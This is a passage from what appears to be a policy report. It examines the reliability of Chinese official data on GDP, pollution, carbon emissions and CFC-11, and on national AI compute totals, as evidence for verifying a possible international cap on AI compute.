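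Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night-time lights to compare democracies with autocracies. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth, and Martinez estimated that they overstate it by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper gives the example of true growth of 2% reported as 2.7%. The 35% is an average across many countries, so it cannot simply be subtracted from China's figure. In an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can check, such as trade, and inflate public investment and government consumption instead. The excess in China's provincial accounts was also in investment.

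As families become richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on food, so the food share is a rough guide to real income. *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu, 2016) uses this pattern to check the official figures. It finds that they made growth look steadier than it was, understating consumption growth in the 1990s and overstating it in the 2000s.

In *Is China Fudging its Figures?*, Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015) measured activity by other countries' reported exports to China and found that Chinese GDP data became much more informative after 2008. This seems to contradict Hsieh and colleagues, who think the data became worse at about the same time. Both could be right, because if officials add one percentage point to growth every year, GDP will still rise and fall with imports, and a test of whether the two move together will not detect the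 extra point.

The studies agree most closely that official growth figures are too smooth. In *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (2025), Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve combined many indicators and estimated that growth fell by five percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015, then recovered. The official series shows hardly any change. An analyst who relied on it would have missed the slump, even if its average for the decade was about right.

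### The dispute over growth in 2025

Barcelona and colleagues found that the problem had largely disappeared since 2020. Their indicator and the official series both showed growth of about 5% in late 2024. Mark Kruger reached a similar conclusion in *Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?* (Yicai, 2025). He used trade figures from about 100 of China's trading partners and a private survey of service firms to estimate growth of 5.7% a year for the six quarters to mid-2025, compared with an official 5.1%.

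Neither method can detect a constant exaggeration. Barcelona and colleagues took the long-run trend from official GDP, and Kruger fitted his model to official growth for 2012–23. If the NBS had overstated growth by two points throughout those years, his model's estimates would also have been two points too high. These studies are good evidence that the official figures did not suddenly become worse, but they do not show that the figures are accurate.

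The Rhodium Group, a US research firm, made its own estimate of China's growth by adding up the parts of GDP. *China's Economy* (Rosen, Wright and colleagues, 2025) puts growth in 2025 at 2.5–3.0%. The table shows how many percentage points each part contributed.

| | NBS, first three quarters | Rhodium, full year |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Investment | 0.9 | −1.2 to −0.7 |
| Net exports | 1.5 | 1.7 |
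| Total growth | 5.2 | 2.5 to 3.0 |

About three-quarters of the gap is in investment. Rhodium's figure for net exports, which trading partners also record, is slightly higher than the government's. The NBS's monthly data showed spending on fixed assets 11% lower in July–November than a year earlier, yet in the official GDP figures investment added to growth in the third quarter. The two measures treat land sales and second-hand equipment differently, but Rosen and colleagues doubted that this could explain such a large difference, and the NBS has not explained it.

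The reported fall in spending on fixed assets may be partly false. OSW, a Polish research institute, could not tell how much of it was a real decline and how much was a correction of figures that officials had inflated earlier. If a city stops exaggerating, its reported investment drops even if it is building as much as before.

Rhodium's totals depend on its own judgement about which indicators to believe, so its 2.5% deserves no more automatic trust than the official 5%. The conflict between the two official investment series is harder to dismiss. *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth* (Tian, Wright and Feng, 2026) also argues from new NBS tables that earlier growth was overstated. As with the coal residual, the bureau had published much of the evidence against its own totals. The dispute will continue, since official growth was 4.6% for the first three quarters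 of 2026 (China Daily, *Real growth story unfolds beyond aggregate numbers*, 2026), while Rhodium had forecast 1.0–2.5% for the year.

### Cases that officials have admitted

In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a north-eastern province, admitted that officials there had faked fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. State media reported that they had inflated revenue by at least 20%. The province's reported GDP for 2016 was about 22% lower than for 2015. A year later Inner Mongolia's reported GDP fell by about 11%, after its statisticians removed some 290 billion yuan of industrial output. By then the authorities had arrested leaders in both places for corruption and accused them of overstating GDP.

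The two cases are a rare test of Hsieh and colleagues' tax method. It identified the right provinces but got the amounts wrong, estimating the 2015 overstatement at about 9% in Liaoning and 15% in Inner Mongolia. Liaoning's false revenue may explain part of the error, because the method assumes nobody inflates tax receipts.

The admissions may not be accurate either, because officials now had an incentive to exaggerate the fraud instead of growth. Xiong noted that the admissions usually came after the previous leaders had lost power, and that a province which admits to being poorer can ask Beijing for more money. A new leader also benefits from a low starting point.

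*Just how far are China's local officials going* (Wei, 2026) describes how Nanning, the capital of the Guangxi region, used a more elaborate method to add 2.83 billion yuan to its 2024 revenue. The city had given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. It later assigned the plots values of up to 500 million yuan and had the companies pay fees for them. The finance department recorded the payments as revenue, then returned the money as compensation for land. Officials used one plot 18 times. The Party's anti-corruption body made the case public in June 2026.

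Anyone who checked Nanning's receipts would have found genuine payments from real companies. Investigators uncovered the fraud only when they traced the money back out. A city could similarly inflate its reported compute by letting several operators each report the same rented servers.

The same announcement also covered local officials who had concealed debt. Beijing rewards revenue and punishes excessive borrowing, so officials have a reason to overstate revenue and understate debt. No single correction for "Chinese local data" would work for both figures.

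### Penalties, and what exposure proves

Firms that file seriously false returns face public listing as dishonest. The state news agency Xinhua reported that revised NBS rules came into force on 1 December 2026. A listing now lasts one to three years, up from one year. Firms must wait a year instead of six months before applying to have their names cleared, and they stay on the list while they appeal. The rules also penalise firms that cheat when applying to be cleared.

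These rules cover only firms. Officials who press firms to change their returns answer to the Party's disciplinary system, which publicizes only selected cases. A listing may worry a supplier that depends on bank credit or government contracts, but it would probably not deter a developer hiding enough chips to train a leading AI model, or a firm acting on a local leader's orders.

A rise in exposed cases could mean that more officials are cheating or that investigators are looking harder. An absence of cases is just as hard to interpret. The government ran a large campaign against false statistics in 1998, and by 2001 the NBS's monthly journal had stopped printing its dramatic reports of fraud, but falsification had probably continued. In the first-published data that Holz used, the provinces' total for industrial output almost matched the national figure in 1998 but exceeded it by 23% in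 2011.

Random audits would show whether reporting is improving better than a list of scandals does. If inspectors chose 500 firms at random every year and published the share with false returns, a fall from 10% to 5% would be real evidence of improvement. The Liaoning and Inner Mongolia cases came to light after their leaders had lost power, which suggests that detection depended partly on politics. Nanning's false figures came to light about eighteen months after the end of the year they covered, whereas some of Liaoning's had stood for five years. The shorter delay is encouraging, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

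### How much Beijing knows

The central government may believe false figures. The worst example is the famine of 1959–61. Local leaders reported huge harvests to please Mao Zedong, and the state took grain based on those reports. Xiong recalled that China exported grain in 1959 and 1960, after the famine had spread across the country, and that the central government provided no relief for the first two years.

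China's leaders have far more sources of information today, and some have openly distrusted their subordinates' reports. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became premier, called GDP figures "man-made" and said he relied on electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. Holz pointed out that Li was talking about Liaoning, the province he then ran. In 2017 the province admitted to faking its data. According to Rosen and colleagues, the *People's Daily* quoted Xi Jinping on its front page in December 2025 telling local officials to stop inflating growth to win promotion, which suggests that the problem has not been solved.

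The NBS introduced online filing for larger firms in 2012 to keep local officials from altering the returns, but officials can still pressure the firms. The NBS also has less political power than the people whose figures it corrects. Hsieh observed that the Party secretaries of the most important regions sit on the Politburo, while the head of the NBS ranks far below them. For years the bureau marked down the provinces' figures without publishing the correction for each province, perhaps to avoid embarrassing provincial leaders.

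The bureau itself also faces pressure. Xiong thought it might hesitate to report growth far below the government's announced target. Eswar Prasad, an economist who used to work on China, recalled a senior official who calculated his own GDP figures and presented them to the State Council, China's cabinet. Two weeks later the bureau wrote to tell the official that no other institution could legally collect GDP data.

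The Standard's *China economy grew below 3 pc in 2025* pointed out that, if Rhodium is right about 2025, Beijing might misjudge how urgently the economy needs help or how strong its position is in trade talks with Washington. The leadership could equally have better figures that it keeps to itself, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell.

### Who would gain from a false compute figure

Before estimating how wrong a declaration might be, a foreign official should find out who gains from each figure in it, and whether they gain from a high figure or a low one. For AI compute, these incentives would change on the day a cap took effect.

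Most incentives currently favour reporting more compute. In 2023 MIIT and five other bodies set a national target of more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025. Provinces and cities set their own targets, and some subsidise firms that build or rent compute. Even idle machines help a mayor meet these targets. If compute were capped, extra capacity would become a liability.

| Who reports | Incentive now | Incentive under a cap |
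|---|---|---|
| Local government | Overstate, to meet targets and attract funds | Understate if Beijing punishes excess; still overstate if it goes on rewarding growth |
| Firm | Overstate to obtain subsidies, but leave out smuggled chips | Understate, to keep more than its quota |
| Central government | Overstate to look strong, or understate to play down gaps in export controls | Understate, to keep more than the agreement allows |

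Past exaggeration of GDP therefore does not mean that a declaration of compute would be too high. An inspector also could not correct a later declaration by subtracting the bias in today's compute totals. The concealed local debt is a closer precedent for declarations under a cap than inflated GDP is, because in that case too the government had given those reporting a reason to keep the figure low.

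The incentive to misreport might change more than once. Suppose an agreement lets each state hold 20% more compute than it declares at the start. A state with 1 million H100-equivalents gains by declaring 1.2 million, because its limit rises from 1.2 million to 1.44 million. Once the limit is fixed, the state gains by understating what it adds. Inspectors would have to check that the chips in the opening declaration exist and that later declarations don't leave any out.

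Some of the old incentives would probably survive as well. If Beijing signed a cap but kept promoting mayors for building data centres, local figures could remain too high while firms hid chips from both local and central government. A figure is easier to believe when overstating it and understating it both cost someone money, as with value-added tax invoices. For example, a fee on every declared chip would discourage overreporting, and confiscating undeclared chips would discourage hiding them.

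Beijing could also make a false declaration in good faith. If ten provinces each reported 100,000 H100-equivalents but four of them had only 80,000 each, the central government would add up the returns and declare 1 million, when the true total was 920,000. Inspectors who visited the four provinces would find 80,000 missing in total, and might well conclude that Beijing had moved them to a secret site.

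The opposite mistake is possible too. If the central government really had hidden 80,000 H100-equivalents somewhere else, the country would hold the 1 million it had declared, and a foreign estimate of the national total would seem to confirm the declaration. Only a count at each site would find the shortfall in the four provinces, and inspectors would still have to determine whether local officials had invented the missing chips or someone had taken them away.

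## Can the meters and auditors be trusted? Pollution and carbon data

A count or meter reading at a single site is only as reliable as the person or machine that takes it. China's environment ministry has faced this problem for decades, because it depends on readings from air monitors, power-station chimneys and coal laboratories run by local officials and firms that often gain from low numbers. Researchers can check many of these readings against satellite data, so outsiders have tested them more directly than the GDP figures.

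### Too many days just under the limit

From 2000, large Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index, and the government counted any day with an index of 100 or less as a "blue-sky day". From 2003, a city needed at least 80% blue-sky days a year to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 it needed 85%. An official could therefore gain much more by changing a reading of 103 to 99 than by changing 160 to 150.

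Pollution varies fairly smoothly, so a city with 20 days between 101 and 105 should have about as many between 96 and 100. If it reports 8 and 32 instead, someone has probably moved a dozen days from above 100 to 100 or below. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012) found a break at 100 in the figures from 37 large cities. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) found the same break in about half the cities it studied, using daily readings of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) for 2001–2010. The suspicious readings tended to fall on days when manipulation was hardest to detect. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were false.

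A break does not prove fraud, since a city might really have closed factories for a few hours on borderline days. The test also misses larger lies, such as officials taking 20% off every reading, because the figures would still vary smoothly. And it needs hundreds of readings, so it would be of little use for a handful of large training runs declared just below a limit.

### What happened when the monitors went online

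City environmental bureaus used to collect pollution readings and send them to Beijing, which did not validate them. The bureaus could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014, the government connected the monitors to a network that sends hourly readings to Beijing and the public at the same time. Software raises an alert if a station's readings are inconsistent with those of nearby stations.

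The cities kept the same instruments and method for PM10, so honest readings should not have changed on the day a city joined the network. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found an immediate and lasting 35% increase in reported PM10 across 654 stations in 123 cities, an average jump of 35 micrograms per cubic metre. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor readings from monitors at US diplomatic posts changed at the same time.

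Greenstone and colleagues also checked for less suspicious explanations. Cities could join before their deadline, perhaps in a season when falling pollution would hide the jump, but the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the cities that waited. The new network's requirement for more hours of data in each daily average did not explain the increase either. Monthly readings varied about 42% more after automation, so the old ones had been too smooth, like the official GDP growth rates.

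The extent of cheating varied between cities. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate test, 33 had a statistically clear jump in reported PM10 after automation, and in 12 it exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and dirtier cities underreported more, while a measure of local corruption predicted very little. Officials also seem to have falsified mainly PM10, which determined the pollution index more than 90% of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% after automation, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. A compute declaration could similarly be accurate in every figure except the one an agreement limits, so an inspector who confirmed the other figures would learn little about that one.

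### Contracts for the firms that ran the monitors

Officials could still interfere with automated monitors. In October 2016 police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air monitors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China chokes on fake emissions data* (2017). Elsewhere, people sprayed water near the sensors. In both cases, someone cleaned the air before it was measured, so a monitor could work correctly and still send Beijing a misleading reading.

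The ministry was already taking control of the stations from the cities. In 2016 it handed nearly 1,500 of them to six private firms, which it chose by tender and paid directly. Each firm received two groups of cities scattered across several provinces. This was meant to prevent close ties with local officials.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) finds that cities formed those ties anyway. The six firms also sold monitoring equipment and services, which city governments could buy for other sites. The study covers every pairing of a city and a firm that did business at least once in 2015–18. Before the reform, the chance of a new contract in any quarter was 12.5%. Afterwards it rose by a further 16.6 percentage points if the firm ran that city's monitors. The increase came mainly from cities whose Party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion.

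Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3–5% less pollution, but satellite estimates for the surrounding area did not change. Local inspectors also became less likely to penalise polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimated that, among the dirtier cities, fine-particle pollution fell by 0.56 micrograms less in those that had hired the firm that monitored them. An earlier study had estimated the total benefit of real-time monitoring at 0.42–0.86 micrograms, so the contracts may have cancelled most or all of it.

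This evidence is statistical and includes no documented case of a firm changing a reading in return for a contract. The satellite figures are averages over a radius of 10 kilometres, so they could miss a real improvement in the few streets around a monitor. But the timing of the contracts and the link with promotion are hard to explain if the firms were independent.

### Chimney readings and satellites

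Power stations have their own automatic monitors, which measure the gases in each chimney. On 1 July 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country, and to 50 in crowded and heavily polluted "key regions". *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compares hourly chimney readings from 256 plants in four provinces with NASA satellite data.

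A satellite cannot separate a plant's gas from its neighbours', so the comparison covers only 35 plants that each had at least half the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres.

| Change after the deadline | Chimney monitors | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Other regions (new limit 200) | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Key regions (new limit 50) | −50.9% | +0.4% |

These are changes in logarithms, so the actual percentage falls are somewhat smaller (50.9% in the table is a drop of about 40%). Outside the key regions, the two sources agreed reasonably well, and almost perfectly when the sample was limited to plants with at least 70% of local capacity. In the key regions, plants reported the largest improvement, but the satellite data showed none.

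The key-region result rests on only 190 monthly observations, compared with 711 elsewhere. Plants might also have moved production to boilers without monitors, which would make the chimney readings correct but incomplete. Karplus and colleagues found no sign that other nearby factories had increased their emissions. But they did find that plants in the key regions, unlike those elsewhere, often reported much better compliance after gaps in their data, which averaged 19 days.

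Not all plants cheated, even under the strictest limit. Those in key regions at first reported exceeding it about half the time, even though the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lighter than the penalty for exceeding the limit.

The clean-up was also real, and it brought one of the largest falls in air pollution on record. A foreign analyst who dismissed all Chinese pollution data as propaganda would have missed it. *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter* used satellite data to estimate that controls had eliminated about 80% of China's potential sulphur dioxide emissions. De Foy, Lu and Streets (2016) found in *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals* that satellite trends agreed well with the official figures for nitrogen oxides up to 2014.

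### Coal samples and the carbon market

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021, at first only for power companies. Each plant receives allowances based on how much electricity and heat it produces, and must buy more if its emissions exceed them. To calculate those emissions, a plant sends coal samples to a laboratory every month to have their carbon content measured.

Plants without samples had to use a default value of 33.56 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule of energy, more than a quarter above the average of 26.32 kilograms that Liu and colleagues had measured for Chinese coal. For a large plant burning coal containing 40 million gigajoules a year, using the default instead of that average would add about 1.06 million tonnes to its reported carbon dioxide. At 50 yuan a tonne, close to the market price in 2021, that would cost the plant 53 million yuan.

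The default was meant to make plants test their coal. But the first round of trading covered emissions from 2019 and 2020, and some plants had not kept samples from those years. In March 2022 the environment ministry named four companies that had helped falsify reports or failed to check them properly (S&P Global, 2022). One of them, the Beijing consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou, had advised clients to prepare fake samples and had altered test reports. It promised in its contract to turn a plant's carbon allowances from a loss into a profit. A laboratory in Liaoning had tested batches of coal together, then issued separate monthly reports with false dates.

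The other two companies were supposed to verify the reports. Qingdao Xinuo's staff mainly walked around the sites and took photographs, and the firm claimed to have checked coal records that did not exist. At SinoCarbon, the people who signed the verification reports had not done the work. SinoCarbon replied that quarantine rules had hampered its staff and that companies had deceived it with false documents. SinoCarbon had helped the ministry design the carbon market, according to China Policy's *Cracking down on carbon cowboys*.

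Conflicts of interest explain only part of this. Zhongtan Nengtou worked for the plants, so it had a reason to please them. But the market's rules let provincial governments hire the verifiers, and a verifier hired that way could still do a careless job, because taking photographs would have cost less than reading the records.

Some of the fake samples may have produced more accurate emissions figures than the default would have. An inspector who finds forged evidence therefore learns that the operator lied, but not what the true figure is.

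### Enforcement since 2022

The ministry found the 2022 cases by sending out 31 inspection teams (Hou, 2022, *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports*). It did not disclose how the four companies were punished, but it promised random inspections with published results. In June 2022 it cut the default value to 30.85 kilograms. S&P Global reported SinoCarbon's view that the government's new measures would weaken the incentive to cheat. Power companies later had to upload their coal data every month, which makes it harder to invent a year of samples afterwards.

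Fines for failing to hand over enough allowances have risen a great deal. In 2021 a company faced a fine of 20,000–30,000 yuan, which is tiny compared with the 53 million in the example above. Since August 2026 it has had to pay 1–5 million yuan at once. If it misses a second deadline, it owes a further five to ten times the market price of allowances, according to China Daily's *Strict penalties show country’s commitment to emissions cuts* (2026). Regulations introduced in 2024 set separate penalties for false data. The fine for obstructing an inspection is still at most 200,000 yuan, so a company with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to keep the inspectors out.

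Fraud continues among monitoring agencies, and in September 2026 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, called it a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). A new environmental code, in force since 15 August, explicitly bans swapping samples, altering monitoring conditions and fabricating records. The environment ministry, the police, the market regulator and the country's top court and prosecutor then issued a joint notice with 11 measures. According to 新京报's *五部门联合出手* (2026), these include rewards for informants, software to flag abnormal data, and new checks on firms already punished. On 27 November China.com.cn again reported joint action by five departments against monitoring agencies.

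In one mundane case, inspectors visited a Shenzhen testing firm in April 2026 and found three reports with moisture readings for which nobody had taken a sample. The Shenzhen environment bureau's order lists surveillance video of the tests among its evidence. As with false GDP data, only random audits could show whether fraud is becoming more or less common.

### CFC-11: detection from abroad

In the cases so far, Beijing was trying to catch local cheats. With CFC-11, foreign scientists found a violation that China had not declared. Manufacturers once used this gas to make insulating foam, but the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased it out because it destroys ozone. According to countries' declarations under the treaty, world production had been close to zero since 2006.

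In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the increase. The evidence suggested new production, probably in eastern Asia. Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11.

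In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind blows from China, pollution causes short spikes in the readings at these stations, and the CFC-11 spikes had grown since 2013. The researchers used weather models to trace where the air had been, then calculated which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the spikes. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei, which explained at least 40–60% of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from western China or most of the rest of the world, so the source of the rest was unknown.

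Chinese authorities inspected more than a thousand firms in 2018 and reported few violations. The amounts they seized were far too small to account for thousands of tonnes of emissions a year. But emissions then fell quickly. Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated in 2021 that eastern China had emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below its 2008–12 average of 7,200 tonnes. They thought action by the government and industry had probably helped prevent a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

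Publicity may not fully explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions of two related chemicals started to fall one or two years earlier, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–18. There is also no good evidence that the central government knew about the illegal production. Its declaration was incomplete, but either ignorance or tolerance could explain that.

Outside detection worked because the gas drifted to instruments that no Chinese official or company could tamper with. But about five years passed between the start of the increase and the first public report, a delay similar to that of the coal correction. AI chips give off no gas that a station in South Korea could identify. Their heat and electricity use are the nearest equivalents, but both are much easier to confuse with those of ordinary industry.

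### Metering a data centre

An electricity meter that reports automatically would stop a data centre's staff from typing in a lower number. But the operator would still control the building and could run a cable around the meter, much as the Xi'an officials blocked the air pipes. The meter therefore needs seals that show tampering, and an inspector needs access to the wiring on both sides of it. An operator could also blame a fault for missing readings during the busiest weeks of a training run.

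An agreement could treat every hour of missing data as an hour at full power. But like the carbon market's default value, this rule would give an operator that had lost its records by accident a strong reason to forge them. Requiring the operator to report a fault within hours, and sending an inspector straight away, would leave less time for forgery. Falsifying a reading or refusing an inspector entry should also carry a heavier penalty than admitting to excess use.

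The operator should not choose or pay the auditor. The city contracts show that this isn't enough if the auditor can sell something else to the operator or the local government. A ban on such sales for several years would help, though it might discourage qualified firms from applying. Fisman and colleagues suggested that this could be why Beijing never imposed one on its six monitoring firms. Independent auditors can also be lazy, so inspectors should repeat a random sample of their work.

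Finally, outside measurements of the site must be precise enough to catch a lie that matters. Satellite data revealed the 3–5% reductions in reported pollution only as an average across many stations over three years. Understating a 100-megawatt data centre's power draw by 5% would hide 5 megawatts, enough to run about 7,000 H100s, not counting cooling. An inspector would need a second reading for that particular site, such as one from the grid substation that supplies it.

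The foreign inspector also needs to receive the data directly. China's automated air monitors let Beijing check its cities, and outsiders could trust the readings partly because the public saw them at the same time as Beijing. If a data centre's meter reported only to a ministry in Beijing, the ministry could catch a dishonest operator, but another country would have no protection if the ministry itself falsified the data.

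## Testing the AI compute totals China already publishes

MIIT and the NDA announce a national total for China's AI compute several times a year. China publishes no meter readings from its data centres, so these announcements are the closest thing so far to a trial declaration. The total rose from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 2,592 in September 2026. The first big jump came mostly from a change in number format. The total for the end of 2025 roughly matches an outside count of chips, but that count is too imprecise to detect an error that would matter to an agreement.

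### The official series

The last column of the table divides each total by the H100's FP16 speed of 989 TFLOPS.

| Date | EFLOPS | Issued by | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | MIIT | not comparable |
| First quarter of 2025 | 748 | MIIT | 0.76 million |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied) | MIIT | 1.07 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | NDA | 1.61 million |
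| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 2.21 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | NDA | 2.48 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | 2.62 million |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | MIIT | 9.91 million |

The latest total is 2,592 EFLOPS, which MIIT announced at a press conference in October (Zhou and Zhao 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). The ministry said the total had grown by 146% in a year, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025.

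MIIT and the NDA have not always agreed. For March 2026, MIIT reported 1,882 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and the figure released at an NDA event was almost identical. For June, MIIT reported 2,185 EFLOPS, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026), but Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2,400, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Hu was probably using the NDA's series, because the 50.9% growth Hu reported since the end of 2025 fits the NDA's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for that date.

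The gap of 215 EFLOPS equals about 217,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as the training run of 3 × 10^26 operations described earlier would need. The agencies may have used different coverage or different cutoff dates. Either reason would be innocent, but a foreign government could not accept official totals that far apart without an explanation.

Mixing the two series also distorts growth. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*, a news article about the 2030 target, treats the difference between MIIT's June figure and the NDA's July figure as growth, which would mean 265 EFLOPS of new compute in a month. Measured from Hu's figure, the increase was only 50 EFLOPS.

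### From 90 to 748 EFLOPS in three months

According to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025), China had 280 EFLOPS of total computing power at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power. MIIT's next figure for intelligent computing power alone was 748 EFLOPS. If the increase from 90 to 748 EFLOPS had been real, China would have installed about 665,000 H100-equivalents in a single quarter.

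The number format explains most of the jump. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) states that the 280 EFLOPS are in FP32, so the 90 within them almost certainly are too. When MIIT announced 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, press reports such as Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) gave no format. That November, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, labeled the 788 as FP16 in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025).

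The total rose by a factor of 8.3, which is within the range a switch of format could produce. Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, is 16 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32. The H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls, is only about 3.4 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32. The effect of switching formats on a national total depends on which chips the country owns.

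A compute total can depend heavily on the number format used. For the four main Nvidia models that China is thought to have bought legally up to April 2025, multiplying estimated sales by rated speed gives about 436 EFLOPS in FP16 but only 80 in FP32. Chinese and smuggled chips would add to both totals, so 90 EFLOPS in FP32 and 748 in FP16 could describe much the same hardware.

This is also why the table has no H100-equivalent for the end of 2024. Dividing 90 EFLOPS by the H100's FP32 speed gives 1.34 million chips, far more than the 0.76 million for the following quarter. The apparent drop of almost half occurs because H20s, which China owned in large numbers, are relatively fast in FP32. Converting to H100-equivalents makes totals easier to picture, but it doesn't make the figures from before and after the format change comparable.

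Two other sets of figures support this explanation. Beijing reported more than 33 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2024, and Shenzhen reported over 62 in March 2025, including some still under construction. Together, the two cities would have had more than the 90 EFLOPS reported for the whole country, presumably because they switched to FP16 before the national statistics did. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated China's AI compute in 2024 at 725 EFLOPS, according to Huanqiu's *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号*. That is close to MIIT's next figure and eight times its previous one.

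Wider coverage may also have contributed. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) gives two totals for all computing power in 2023: 230 EFLOPS, counting what was installed in data centres, and 435 EFLOPS, counting servers shipped over six years. Switching from the first method to the second would almost double a total, which is still far short of an eightfold increase.

The change of format confused at least one Chinese newspaper. *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025), in People's Posts and Telecommunications News, described the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of the country's total computing power. That would make the total about 2,140 EFLOPS, but it had been 280 three months earlier. The 35% probably belongs to the old FP32 series, because the government's 2023 compute plan, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown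 University, had set the same share as a target for 2025.

The switch to FP16 was reasonable, but the official announcements would have been much easier to use if they had included an FP16 figure for 2024. The series has used FP16 consistently since then. A Xinhua report carried by the National Bureau of Statistics of China labels the June 2026 total as FP16 and gives growth of 177%. That growth rate matches the 788 announced a year earlier, so MIIT had not revised the older figure.

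### The doubling in late 2025

China's published AI compute total rose from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 1,590 EFLOPS in December, both in FP16. The December figure comes from the NDA's annual report, as summarised in Huanqiu's *我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). A change of reporting agency is unlikely to explain the increase, because the head of the NDA gave a figure of 780 EFLOPS in August, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025).

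The increase equals about 811,000 H100-equivalents in six months. China bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerator cards in 2024, according to IDC data quoted by CAICT. At that rate, it would have bought about 1.35 million in the second half of 2025, and those cards would have needed to average 60% of an H100's speed to account for the rise. An H20 has 15% of an H100's speed, Huawei's Ascend 910B, one of the most common Chinese AI chips, has about 34%, and its successor, the 910C, has about 77%.

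The timing of the growth is also odd. The total grew by only 40 EFLOPS between the first and second quarters of 2025, while Nvidia was selling its last H20s in China. After those sales stopped, growth rose to 266 EFLOPS in the third quarter and 536 in the fourth, then fell to 292 in the first quarter of 2026.

Chinese production and smuggling probably explain most of the increase, but not all of it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese firms had sold about 904,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips in total, and that smugglers brought in another 312,000 during 2025. If half of each group went into service between July and December 2025, they would add 608,000 H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of the official increase. That assumption is generous, because Huawei had been producing its two main chips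 since early 2024.

Several things could account for the rest. Operators may have taken months to install H20s they bought before April. Chinese chip production may have been closer to ChinaTalk's upper estimate of 1.1 million. Local officials, who had targets to meet by the end of 2025, may have inflated their figures. Or the agencies may have counted existing data centres they had previously missed.

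The last of these explanations has some support. By August 2025, MIIT's new monitoring platform had connected ten provinces, and it later connected the other 21. The number of data-centre racks (the cabinets that hold servers) rose by 27% in the second half of the year, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million. That increase was unusually fast, though builders can add that many racks in six months. Better counting would raise both the rack and compute totals.

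If coverage did improve, the growth rate of 102% in half a year is misleading, even though the December total is more complete than the June one. China's coal statistics, by contrast, were a better guide to growth than to the total. A foreign analyst who took the doubling as evidence that export controls had suddenly failed would be making the same kind of mistake as those who announced a historic fall in China's emissions in 2014.

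### Local figures against the national total

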